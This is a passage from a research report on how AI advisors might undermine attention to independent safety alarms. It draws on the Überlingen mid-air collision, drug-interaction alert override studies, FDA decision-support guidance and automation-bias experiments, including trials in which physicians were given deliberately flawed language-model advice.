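| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing, which is already descending, to descend faster. |
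| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the traffic is on its right. It is on the left. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent. The controller, now busy with the late arrival, does not hear. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot points this out again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

The Tupolev's crew were paying attention. They had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute, they heard the alarm, and one of them brought it up twice. But the controller had begun giving an instruction seven seconds before the alarm gave its own. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction resolved the crew's uncertainty, and that hearing it again confirmed their decision. The investigators believed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

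The alarm was independent and correct, and the Tupolev's crew noticed it but didn't follow it. Separate equipment delivered the warning, but neither that separation nor the crew's manuals settled whether they should obey it or the controller. One passage in the Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions, while another prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to controllers, and the FAA notes that this word led some airlines to train crews to seek a controller's agreement before following the alarm. The Boeing's crew had learned to treat TCAS as a last line of defence that overrides the controller. Each crew followed its training, and both aircraft descended.

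### The precedence rule

In August 2002 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sent governments an urgent letter about TCAS, which it calls ACAS. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) reprints training guidance from 1997, which already stated that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the alarm. Five years later, pilots were still not following that guidance consistently. In January 2001 a Japanese airliner had also descended on a controller's instruction when its TCAS called for a climb, while the other aircraft was descending as its own TCAS instructed. They narrowly missed each other, and an abrupt manoeuvre seriously injured people on board.

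ICAO then strengthened its operating procedures, effective November 2003. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons. A controller may unknowingly contradict the alarm, and a pilot who moves against a coordinated instruction may fly into the other aircraft.

The rule is now law in many places. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the alarm immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports the alarm, the controller, who is the adviser in this case, must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

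A rule alone did not fix everything. In 2008 the US regulator was still reminding airlines to follow the alarm. A review of flights had also found that pilots sometimes moved the wrong way in response to one TCAS message, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Engineers replaced the message with "Level off, level off".

### How far the comparison holds

An AI advisor could easily end up in the same position as the Zurich controller. It gives advice in confident language, often before the alarm sounds, and it may have no information about the alarm. Like the crew who had just begun to descend, a doctor who has just accepted the advisor's treatment plan would have to reopen a question that seemed settled in order to change course. A second message from the advisor supporting the plan would make that harder. Hospitals could also repeat the "backup" mistake by describing the drug alarm to new staff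 as a backup for the AI.

TCAS and drug alarms differ in other ways, and most of the differences weaken the argument for giving a drug alarm automatic precedence. TCAS has better information than the controller about an imminent collision because the controller's radar is less accurate and updates more slowly, according to a FlightGlobal report on advice to pilots. An AI advisor, however, may have more information than the drug alarm, which might check only a pair of drug names. TCAS also gives the pilot a specific instruction coordinated with the other aircraft, while a drug alarm may only report a problem and leave the remedy to the doctor. Finally, a doctor usually has time to phone a pharmacist, but a flight crew with 35 seconds to respond does not have time for a similar check.

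Controllers' instructions normally bind pilots, so the Tupolev's captain had a strong reason to obey. Doctors don't have to obey an AI advisor, which ought to make its advice easier to disregard than a controller's instructions. But the phishing analysts in Bono's trial were also free to disagree with their AI agent, and its wrong clearances still misled many of them.

An alarm can remain independent of an AI advisor and still send it warnings. After Überlingen, the German investigators recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to controllers, and ICAO listed the idea for further study. The controller, as the adviser, would then receive the instructions but be unable to alter or delay them. An AI advisor that received the warfarin alarm in this way could stop recommending the antibiotic, or at least mention the warning.

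### Urgent alarms and the US medical regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a distinction based on urgency, though for a different purpose. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals counts as a medical device and so falls under the agency's oversight. To stay outside that category, software must meet four legal criteria, one of which is that it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

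In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this test because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. A program that analyses patient records to detect sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The agency bases this view on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which it says increases when people must act urgently. It counts as automation bias both following wrong advice and the problem of silence described above, where people fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

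FDA lists drug-interaction notices among its examples of software that is not a device, provided that the health professional can review their basis. The advisor in the warfarin case might also avoid device requirements. FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce those requirements for software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The inputs in that example don't include the patient's other medications. A hospital could therefore use such an advisor alongside an interaction alarm without FDA having reviewed either as a device or the two together.

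The 2026 guidance is looser than the version it replaced. According to the National Law Review, FDA removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail another criterion, which requires software to support a professional's judgement and not direct it. A correction on January 29 deleted a further reference. Time-critical software still fails the independent-review criterion. Goodman and Morgan argue that being able to trace an AI's reasoning isn't enough, and that researchers need to find out how much information an AI should give a doctor, when, and in what form.

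FDA's guidance gives some support to the case for independence, since the agency recognises that people check software least when time is short. But FDA uses the guidance to decide which products get regulatory scrutiny. The guidance doesn't require a sepsis alarm to run separately from an AI advisor, or give the alarm precedence when the two disagree.

### Conflicting signals and bad alarms

Keeping the channels separate has a drawback. When an alarm and an advisor disagree, a busy person has to work out which is right, as the Tupolev's crew did in the half minute before they died. An advisor that had already combined all the evidence would spare them this decision. Separation also doesn't make an alarm more accurate, so one that is mostly wrong will stay mostly wrong.

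Combining the channels, however, only moves the disagreement into the software, where the advisor settles it and the person may never learn of it. Aviation instead sets the order of priority beforehand, including between alarms. Under ICAO procedures, warnings of a stall, windshear or approaching ground take priority over TCAS. When a ground or windshear warning is active, TCAS automatically stops giving spoken instructions, so the crew don't hear conflicting instructions from two alarms. Designers of AI advisors could apply a similar order of priority on screen.

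A strict order of priority makes sense only for alarms that deserve it. Let v be an alarm's positive predictive value, H the harm avoided by obeying a real alarm and C the cost of obeying a false one. Always obeying the alarm is better than always ignoring it if vH is greater than (1 − v)C, or

H/C > (1 − v)/v.

Acting on an alarm that is right half the time is justified if the harm it prevents is worse than one needless change. For the prescribing alarm that is right 9% of the time, the harm must be more than about ten times as bad as a needless change. A serious bleed may well be that much worse than switching antibiotics, but a mild stomach upset isn't. Judging each alarm individually could do better than either blanket rule, if doctors had the time and attention.

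Bad alarms can be fixed while keeping them independent of the advisor. Early versions of TCAS, for example, produced nuisance alarms. A 1993 revision reduced them at low altitudes, and the next version, approved in 1997, aimed to cut the total number of instructions, according to the FAA. Engineers made these changes between versions, using evidence from real flights, and the rules stayed fixed while crews flew with each version. Controllers had no switch to silence the alarm when they thought it was wrong. Under ISA-18.2, plants likewise review each alarm, record its cause, consequences and required response, and remove alarms that don't need a response.

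AI can help with this work without coming between the alarm and the person, as Emerson's agent does when it picks out nuisance alarms. A hospital could use a language model to find warnings that doctors override for good reason, and pharmacists would then decide which rules to change. The hospital might limit the warfarin alarm to strongly interacting antibiotics in patients with no clotting test booked, and require the doctor to answer it before signing any order, including one the advisor drafted. That alarm might be right often enough to take priority. For the many weaker warnings, the doctor would still have to weigh the alarm against the advisor.

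## Why people override alarms

A doctor who overrides a warfarin interaction alarm may have judged it irrelevant to the patient, or may have been too overloaded to take it in. If the alarm seemed irrelevant, an AI advisor could help by explaining why the interaction is dangerous given the patient's age and kidney function. If the doctor was overloaded, the explanation would be one more thing to read, and showing less on the screen might help more.

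### Override rates and what they hide

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alarms. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Another meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated a rate of 90% across 16 articles. Chance explained almost none of the variation among those articles, so an average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

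Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4%, for warnings about doses in patients with poor kidney function, to 100%, for allergy warnings in outpatients. For drug interaction warnings alone, the range was 0% to 95%.

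One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several kinds of alarm in outpatient practices. The last column below combines the study's two figures to give the number of inappropriate overrides per 100 alarms.

| Alarm | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred substitute drug available | 85% | 57% | 37 |
| Unsuitable for patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
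| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alarms more often than interaction alarms, but inappropriate overrides were more than eight times as common for interaction alarms. A hospital that used only override rates to set priorities would try to fix the allergy alarms first.

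The experts' judgements are not very reliable either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight and colleagues examined interaction alarms in primary care practices over the same three years as Nanji's study, which Slight also worked on. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Even among these clinicians, reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study. Different samples may explain part of that gap, but the reviewers' criteria probably matter too.

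Inappropriate overrides carry more risk than appropriate ones. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues summarise, Wong and colleagues counted 11.4 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides of interaction alarms, against 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. Clinicians overrode 92% of interaction alarms, and a pharmacist judged 82% of those overrides appropriate. Per 100 alarms, that is about 75 appropriate overrides with 1.5 actual or potential injuries and 17 inappropriate overrides with 1.9, so the inappropriate ones made up less than a fifth of overrides but led to more than half of the injuries.

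The reasons clinicians enter when they override alarms don't help much in finding that fifth. A common one is "will monitor", which may be a real plan or just the quickest button to click. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where software raised 323 alarms for every 100 inpatient drug orders. Clinicians there overrode 95% of all alarms, and for 37.7% the record contained no reason.

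### Telling fatigue from judgement

People in the field routinely blame high override rates on alarm fatigue, but they seldom say how to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched three databases for systematic reviews of alarms aimed at clinicians and found 22 that reported some relevant measure. Only one defined alarm fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alarms as a proxy. Twelve reviews counted alarms, ten reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

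The right remedy depends on why people override alarms. Ray and colleagues reason that a fatigued person stops distinguishing between alarms, so override rates should be similar for every type. The most relevant type would then have the most inappropriate overrides, because more of its alarms deserve a response. The clinicians in Nanji's study instead overrode interaction alarms less often than several other types, but were usually wrong when they did. Ray and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were still distinguishing between alarms and had underestimated interactions, perhaps because of poor design. If so, making the alarms more selective might do little good and could remove some that were needed. Stating the severity of the interaction more clearly would be a better remedy.

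At another hospital in Poly's review, Straichman and colleagues found override rates between 92% and 96% for every type of alarm they reported. Staff overrode alarms about major interactions just as often as alarms about interactions in general. This pattern looks more like fatigue, but pharmacists judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate, so the rates may be uniform because most of the alarms were poor.

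Elsewhere, people override alarms somewhat selectively, taking more care when more is at stake. In an emergency department that generated 102,887 alarms, doctors still overrode 57% of those for the most severely ill patients, compared with 69% of those for the least ill, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alarm fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. Correct overrides count as appropriate responses. The comparison over time is meant to separate fatigue from a busy season or a badly designed alarm that people never heeded. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that others still need to test.

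When most alarms are false, this measure can improve as doctors become less attentive. In the earlier example, 95 of 1,085 alarms were real. If an attentive doctor acted on 90 of the real ones and needlessly changed 200 harmless orders, that doctor would have responded appropriately to 90 real alarms and 790 false ones, or 81% of the total. A worn-out doctor who overrode everything would have responded appropriately to all 990 false alarms, or 91% of the total. Counting only the real alarms avoids this problem, since the rate then falls from 95% to zero. But experts would have to review about 1,100 alarms to find those 95, and a hospital whose staff have ignored alarms for years has no baseline from when they paid attention.

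### Too many alarms, too often repeated

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alarm fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alarms about drug interactions and allergies. If overload causes fatigue, clinicians with more alarms and more complex work should accept a smaller share of alarms. If desensitisation causes it, clinicians should respond well to a new alarm at first, then less as they get used to it.

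The results supported overload as an explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, which would lower the typical acceptance rate from about 19% to roughly 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points.

Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug alarms. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of the repeats of drug alarms they had overridden the first time, and 58.4% of the repeats of those they had first accepted. Overriding a repeat is often sensible, because the clinician has already weighed the risk and the patient may have taken both drugs for months without trouble. But if the first override was a mistake, or the patient's kidneys have since got worse, the clinician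 will almost certainly override the repeat anyway.

The evidence for desensitisation was weak. Responses peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders, and that was for flu vaccination, which becomes less useful late in the season anyway. But in an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to an alarm about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York clinicians were already getting thousands of reminders a year, so their responsiveness may have been too low to fall much further.

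Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted about as many alarms as their colleagues. But yearly totals are a crude measure of workload, because they don't show whether a clinician was interrupted or running late when the alarm appeared.

Some of the results also do not fit the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alarms per visit accepted more reminders, which Ancker and colleagues suspect reflects some unmeasured difference, such as having patients on many medicines. The typical clinician accepted almost none of the drug alarms, so any further drop in acceptance would have been hard to detect. The researchers also could not check which overrides were appropriate.

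In a smaller study that they cite, reviewers did check, using patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of warfarin interaction alarms. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alarms that arrived at the same time. For the doctor in the running example, this suggests that the warfarin alarm is more likely to be overridden inappropriately if it appears with four trivial ones. It is unknown whether an advisor's paragraph would have the same effect as a trivial alarm, but the paragraph would also take time to read.

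Removing alarms can lower the override rate without changing anybody's behaviour. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alarms. At the original rate, pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alarms and accept 7. If the hospital deletes 50 alarms that they always overrode, they override 43 of the remaining 50 and accept the same 7, so the rate falls to 86%. The pharmacists would benefit from 50 fewer interruptions, but they might pay no more attention to the alarms that remain.

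### Irrelevant alarms and the use of context

The low predictive value in the earlier worked example is realistic. When pharmacists reviewed 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals, they found 15,860 potential drug interactions and considered 27% of them relevant to the patient. About 1 in 200 probably or certainly caused harm. An alarm that fired for every potential interaction would have been irrelevant nearly three times out of four.

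Giving doctors more information about the patient, as an AI advisor would, may not stop them from overriding alarms. A randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient doctors tested this on alarms for drug combinations that raise potassium in the blood, which can be fatal. One group saw the patient's latest potassium and kidney results with the alarm, and the other saw the ordinary alarm. Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013) reported that a high potassium result did not make doctors significantly more likely to avoid the combination. Of the ten patients with the highest potassium who received the drugs despite the alarm, four developed dangerously high potassium, and two of those needed hospital treatment.

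For patients at normal risk, doctors who saw the added results heeded 14.6% of alarms, compared with 18.6% in the other group. The extra information seems to have reassured doctors about these patients without making them more worried about high-risk ones. Two pharmacy professors writing in Pharmacy Times suspected that the presentation was too routine, and suggested naming the possible outcome and using colours or icons to show urgency. The trial didn't record whether doctors ordered extra blood tests or lowered the dose, so some doctors who appeared to neglect an alarm may have been giving good care.

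*Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a hospital study of software that had given its strongest warning for every combination of drugs that can raise potassium. After the change, the patient's laboratory results determined whether the software gave the strongest warning, advised monitoring potassium, or issued a notice that doctors never saw. The number of alarms fell from 1,461 to 89, and acceptance rose from 24.4% to 87.6%.

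The acceptance rate rose sharply, but the same figures imply that accepted alarms fell from about 356 to 78. The software had stopped raising many alarms that doctors used to act on. Some of those actions were surely needless changes to safe prescriptions, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how many. The study also compared two periods without a separate control group.

Still, doctors responded far more often when software used the potassium result to decide whether to interrupt them than they did in the trial, where the alarm printed the result and left them to judge whether it mattered. An AI advisor that adds a well-written explanation to each alarm, without changing which alarms appear, resembles the trial's approach, which failed. However, the trial's doctors got only numbers, and a language model could tell them in plain words what a potassium of 5.6 means for the prescription they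 are writing. Nobody knows yet how much difference that would make.

### Timing, display and the person who receives the alarm

People also dismiss relevant alarms that arrive at the wrong moment. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and quickly closing an alarm about something else. They also complained of time pressure and too much information. But they valued some alarms for saving them effort, and one wanted a new alarm for when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Some reported little fatigue from useless alarms because they had stopped relying on them, so low fatigue in a staff survey does not show that the alarms are working.

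Display matters too. In a retrospective analysis of 50,788 interaction alarms, those with a better display, judged by features such as colour and shape, had almost five times the odds of acceptance. Designers may have saved the most prominent displays for the most serious interactions, so not all of that difference need come from the display. (Trials comparing interruptive and passive alarms are a separate body of evidence.)

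The same alarm can also be informative to one person and redundant to another. Nurse practitioners in Ancker and colleagues' study were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alarms, after adjustment for patient complexity. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely and have less training in pharmacology, so they may learn more from the alarms. In the emergency department, junior doctors overrode 64% of alarms and senior faculty 56%, so experience doesn't always make people more dismissive.

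### Bedside monitors and alarm floods

Prescribing alarms usually fail because a correct general rule doesn't apply to the patient. Bedside monitors can also fail because the measurement is wrong, for instance when a sensor slips, and they produce many more alarms. The 2 million alerts a month from 66 intensive-care beds, mentioned earlier, amount to about 1,000 per bed per day. That is too many for a nurse to investigate each one, although many alerts of this kind make no sound.

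Newer wearable monitors haven't solved this. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of the effects of alarms from such devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and in some hospitals they deliberately switched alarms off. Overload and irrelevance are hard to separate here because false alarms create most of the load.

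Operators in industrial plants can be overloaded even when every alarm is accurate. On July 24, 1994, a lightning storm disrupted operations at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers commonly call it an alarm flood when one operator gets more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. The investigators concluded that there were too many alarms and they were poorly prioritized, that the displays didn't help the operators understand what was happening, and that their training hadn't prepared them for a long disruption.

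A single fault can push dozens of measurements past their limits. Each alarm is then correct, but the operator needs to know what caused them all, and more precise limits would not help with that. This is the strongest reason for wanting software that summarises alarm floods, as Emerson's agent does. But a flood is also when operators have the least time to read an advisor's explanation, let alone check it.

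### Whether drug-interaction alarms help patients

Overriding drug interaction alarms would matter less if the alarms did not help patients, and the evidence that they do is thin. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight studies good enough to include, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in all. The alarms had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds of these interactions were 14% lower with alarms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. Deaths were rare and did not differ significantly, at 0.14% with alarms and 0.07% without.

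These results don't rule out a useful benefit. Suppose that interactions harm 1% of patients and that alarms lower the odds of harm by 14%. A trial would need roughly 75,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, even with ideal randomisation of individual patients. Holbrook and colleagues' eight studies together had little more than a quarter of that total.

Reviews with looser standards are more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies of all kinds of prescribing alarms, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Drug-interaction alarms did worse than most, improving prescribing in 5 of 10 studies, while alarms that check doses against a safe range improved it in 6 of 7. Weak study designs may also exaggerate the benefit. About 89% of the studies without randomisation found one, compared with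 62% of the randomised trials. Few studies measured patient outcomes, and most of those reported a benefit. However, researchers ended one trial early because a near hard stop on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the combination in the running example, had delayed necessary treatment.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices, rates the evidence that medication decision support prevents drug injuries as low in strength for such systems in general and moderate for improved or targeted versions. This fits the override studies, in which a small share of alarms accounts for much of the avoidable harm. An AI advisor that drew doctors' attention away from interaction alarms would therefore harm few patients, and an average override rate would barely reflect that harm.

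## Whether relying on an advisor makes people miss other signals

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have given a language-model advisor to a randomly chosen group of people and measured how they responded to existing alarms. Such a trial might give the advisor to half the doctors in a hospital, leave everyone's prescribing alarms unchanged, and compare how often each half acted on the alarms that mattered.

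The randomised trial in Penda's Kenyan clinics nearly tested whether relying on an AI advisor makes clinicians miss other signals. The clinics' software already had simple decision rules, and Agweyu and colleagues compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. They found no clear difference in prescribing. The odds of correct antibiotic use were 14% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 52% lower to 55% higher. They also recorded how clinicians responded to the AI's red alerts. Recording responses to the older rules in both groups would have provided much of the evidence needed to tell whether clinicians with the AI paid less attention to those rules.

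The closest experiments each match this question only in part. Several gave people an automated aid and a more reliable source of information, but the aid gave short messages instead of fluent advice. Others used a language model but had no alarm.

Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when a doctor chooses the antibiotic without the advisor's help and never thinks about warfarin because the advisor raised no objection. A commission error is doing something wrong because the aid recommended it, as when a doctor orders the antibiotic because the advisor's plan recommends it.

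### An aid beside accurate gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested people who had an imperfect aid and perfect instruments on the same screen. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. Their most demanding job was keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

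Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but said that the gauges and map were always accurate. Each student faced 100 events over eight short flights. The aid did not announce six of the events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

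| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure for unaided students on the six wrong-advice events follows from the other totals. On the silent events, any response counted as correct, since it showed that the student had noticed.)

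Students with the aid made 2.44 omission errors on average out of a possible six, while unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. Skitka elsewhere reports that aided students were 65% accurate on these events, but only the 2.44 figure fits the overall total. Commission errors were more common. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

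The aid still improved the overall score because it was right on 88% of events, so that score doesn't show the extra omissions. If the students' habits had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped improving the score once it failed on roughly 20% of events, instead of the actual 12%.

Although students with the aid gave the gauges less attention, they tracked the target no better than students without it and found the work just as hard. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

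A follow-up with 144 students tested some remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some had training that told them they must check every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. None of this significantly reduced either omission or commission errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. This may be because people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue to check anything when the advisor is silent.

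The gauges resemble a passive alarm. Students had to look at them to learn anything, and a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. The omission results therefore carry over best to warnings that a doctor could overlook while reading an advisor's plan, such as a yellow line under an order. Interruptive alarms, which stop the doctor's work, are much harder to miss. The commission results are more worrying for these alarms, because the students followed the aid against instruments they knew to be perfect, and few doctors trust a drug-interaction alarm that much.

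### Correct, incorrect and absent prescribing alarms

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues ran a similar test with drug alarms in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine patients each on simulated software. Each patient's medication list contained one drug that would be dangerous for that patient.

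For three of the patients, the software raised a correct alarm about the dangerous drug. For another three, it raised no alarm about that drug and a false alarm about a safe one. For the rest, it had no alarms, and the students knew this. A trustworthy drug reference was always available on screen. The researchers told the students that the alarms were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference.

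| | No alarms | Correct alarms | Incorrect alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors: missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors: withheld the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alarms helped students a lot. But when students expected the software to warn them and it didn't, they caught less than a quarter of the dangerous drugs, compared with about half when they had no alarms, although they had the same reference at hand in both cases. Even so, these rates imply that an alarm system needs to catch only about 41% of dangerous drugs to leave students better off on average.

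The omission result is hard to interpret because whenever the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alarm about another. A student who had dealt with that alarm may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The extra misses could come from students taking the lack of a warning to mean the drug was safe, from distraction by the false alarm, or from both. Either would matter for an AI advisor, which may give no warning about warfarin while warning at length about something else.

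In this experiment, students relied on the alarms and neglected the drug reference. If a hospital adds an AI advisor and doctors come to rely on it to check prescriptions, they could neglect the alarms in the same way. But a prescribing alarm can interrupt a doctor, whereas the students had to open the reference themselves.

The participants were students treating imaginary patients, and Lyell and colleagues caution that the size of the effect in real clinics will differ. About half of the alarms the students saw were correct, a larger share than in many real systems. The students overrode only 8.3% of the correct alarms, whereas clinicians in practice override most interaction alarms. Experienced doctors know more about drugs and might catch more on their own. They have also learned to distrust alarms, which could make them more likely to side with an advisor.

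### AI suggestions in a simulated control room

An experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant comes closer to the case of an advisor working beside existing alarms. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 people in two groups. Both groups had a list of alarms and on-screen procedures for handling each one. One group also had a box in which an AI system named the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before any alarm, and gave steps for fixing it. The system, which was not a language model, combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning, a method that learns control actions by trial and error. When its suggestion changed, a button in the box blinked to attract the operator's attention.

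The researchers tracked the operators' eye movements and recorded how many alarms sounded, how many the operators acknowledged and how many they silenced. Operators with the AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more closely and had fewer alarms. But while a critical alarm was active, they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. They also reported less awareness of the situation, although the paper's abstract describes an increase. Some operators relied on the AI alone, some ignored it and used the procedures, and some checked one against the other.

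This suggests that an advisor draws people's eyes away from the material around it, but that material was the procedures, so the experiment can't show that people neglected alarms in favour of the AI. Abbas and colleagues averaged results across scenarios and compared the groups without testing most of the differences for statistical significance. They also treated the AI's advice as optimal, so nobody had to choose between a correct alarm and bad advice.

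*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. It covers 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran the same simulated plant in four groups with increasing levels of support. In two simpler scenarios, people with the AI reacted faster and performed better overall than people who had the same alarms and procedures without it. Fewer alarms sounded, probably because they fixed faults earlier. The 2024 paper reported lower overall performance for the AI group, but the later paper deserves more weight because it tested each scenario separately.

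The third scenario was an alarm flood, in which operators had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague repaired the cooling system. The AI's advantages disappeared here, and the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018). The researchers tested ten measures in this scenario, so if the measures were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. In an earlier step, sorting the alarms by priority without AI advice reduced failures in the flood.

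It is also unclear whether acknowledging more alarms is good. Amazu and colleagues treat it in one place as a sign of better alarm management and in another as a sign that operators hadn't picked out the critical alarm. Operators can also acknowledge an alarm just to stop the noise. The outcome that matters is whether people took the right action after the important alarms, and the number of acknowledgments doesn't measure that.

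### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Researchers have also planted errors in the advice of language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

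Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had none. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so the physicians with flawed advice may have done as well as they would have alone.

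In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

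Physicians who thought that at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw no support. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so part of this difference may arise because physicians already persuaded by the answer read its citations more generously. Still, these physicians were checking the advice, as people usually recommend, and for many of them the check made a wrong answer look better.

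Both studies mainly concern commission errors. Neither tested a plan that is correct in what it includes but leaves out a hazard, as in the warfarin case. Bono's phishing trial is closer, because analysts who saw the AI wrongly clear an email missed far more threats than analysts who saw no verdict. But explicitly calling an email safe is a stronger signal than failing to mention a hazard.

The order of events also matters. Chanda's physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which they then had a reason to defend. A doctor who reads the advisor's plan first has not committed to their own answer when the alarm appears.

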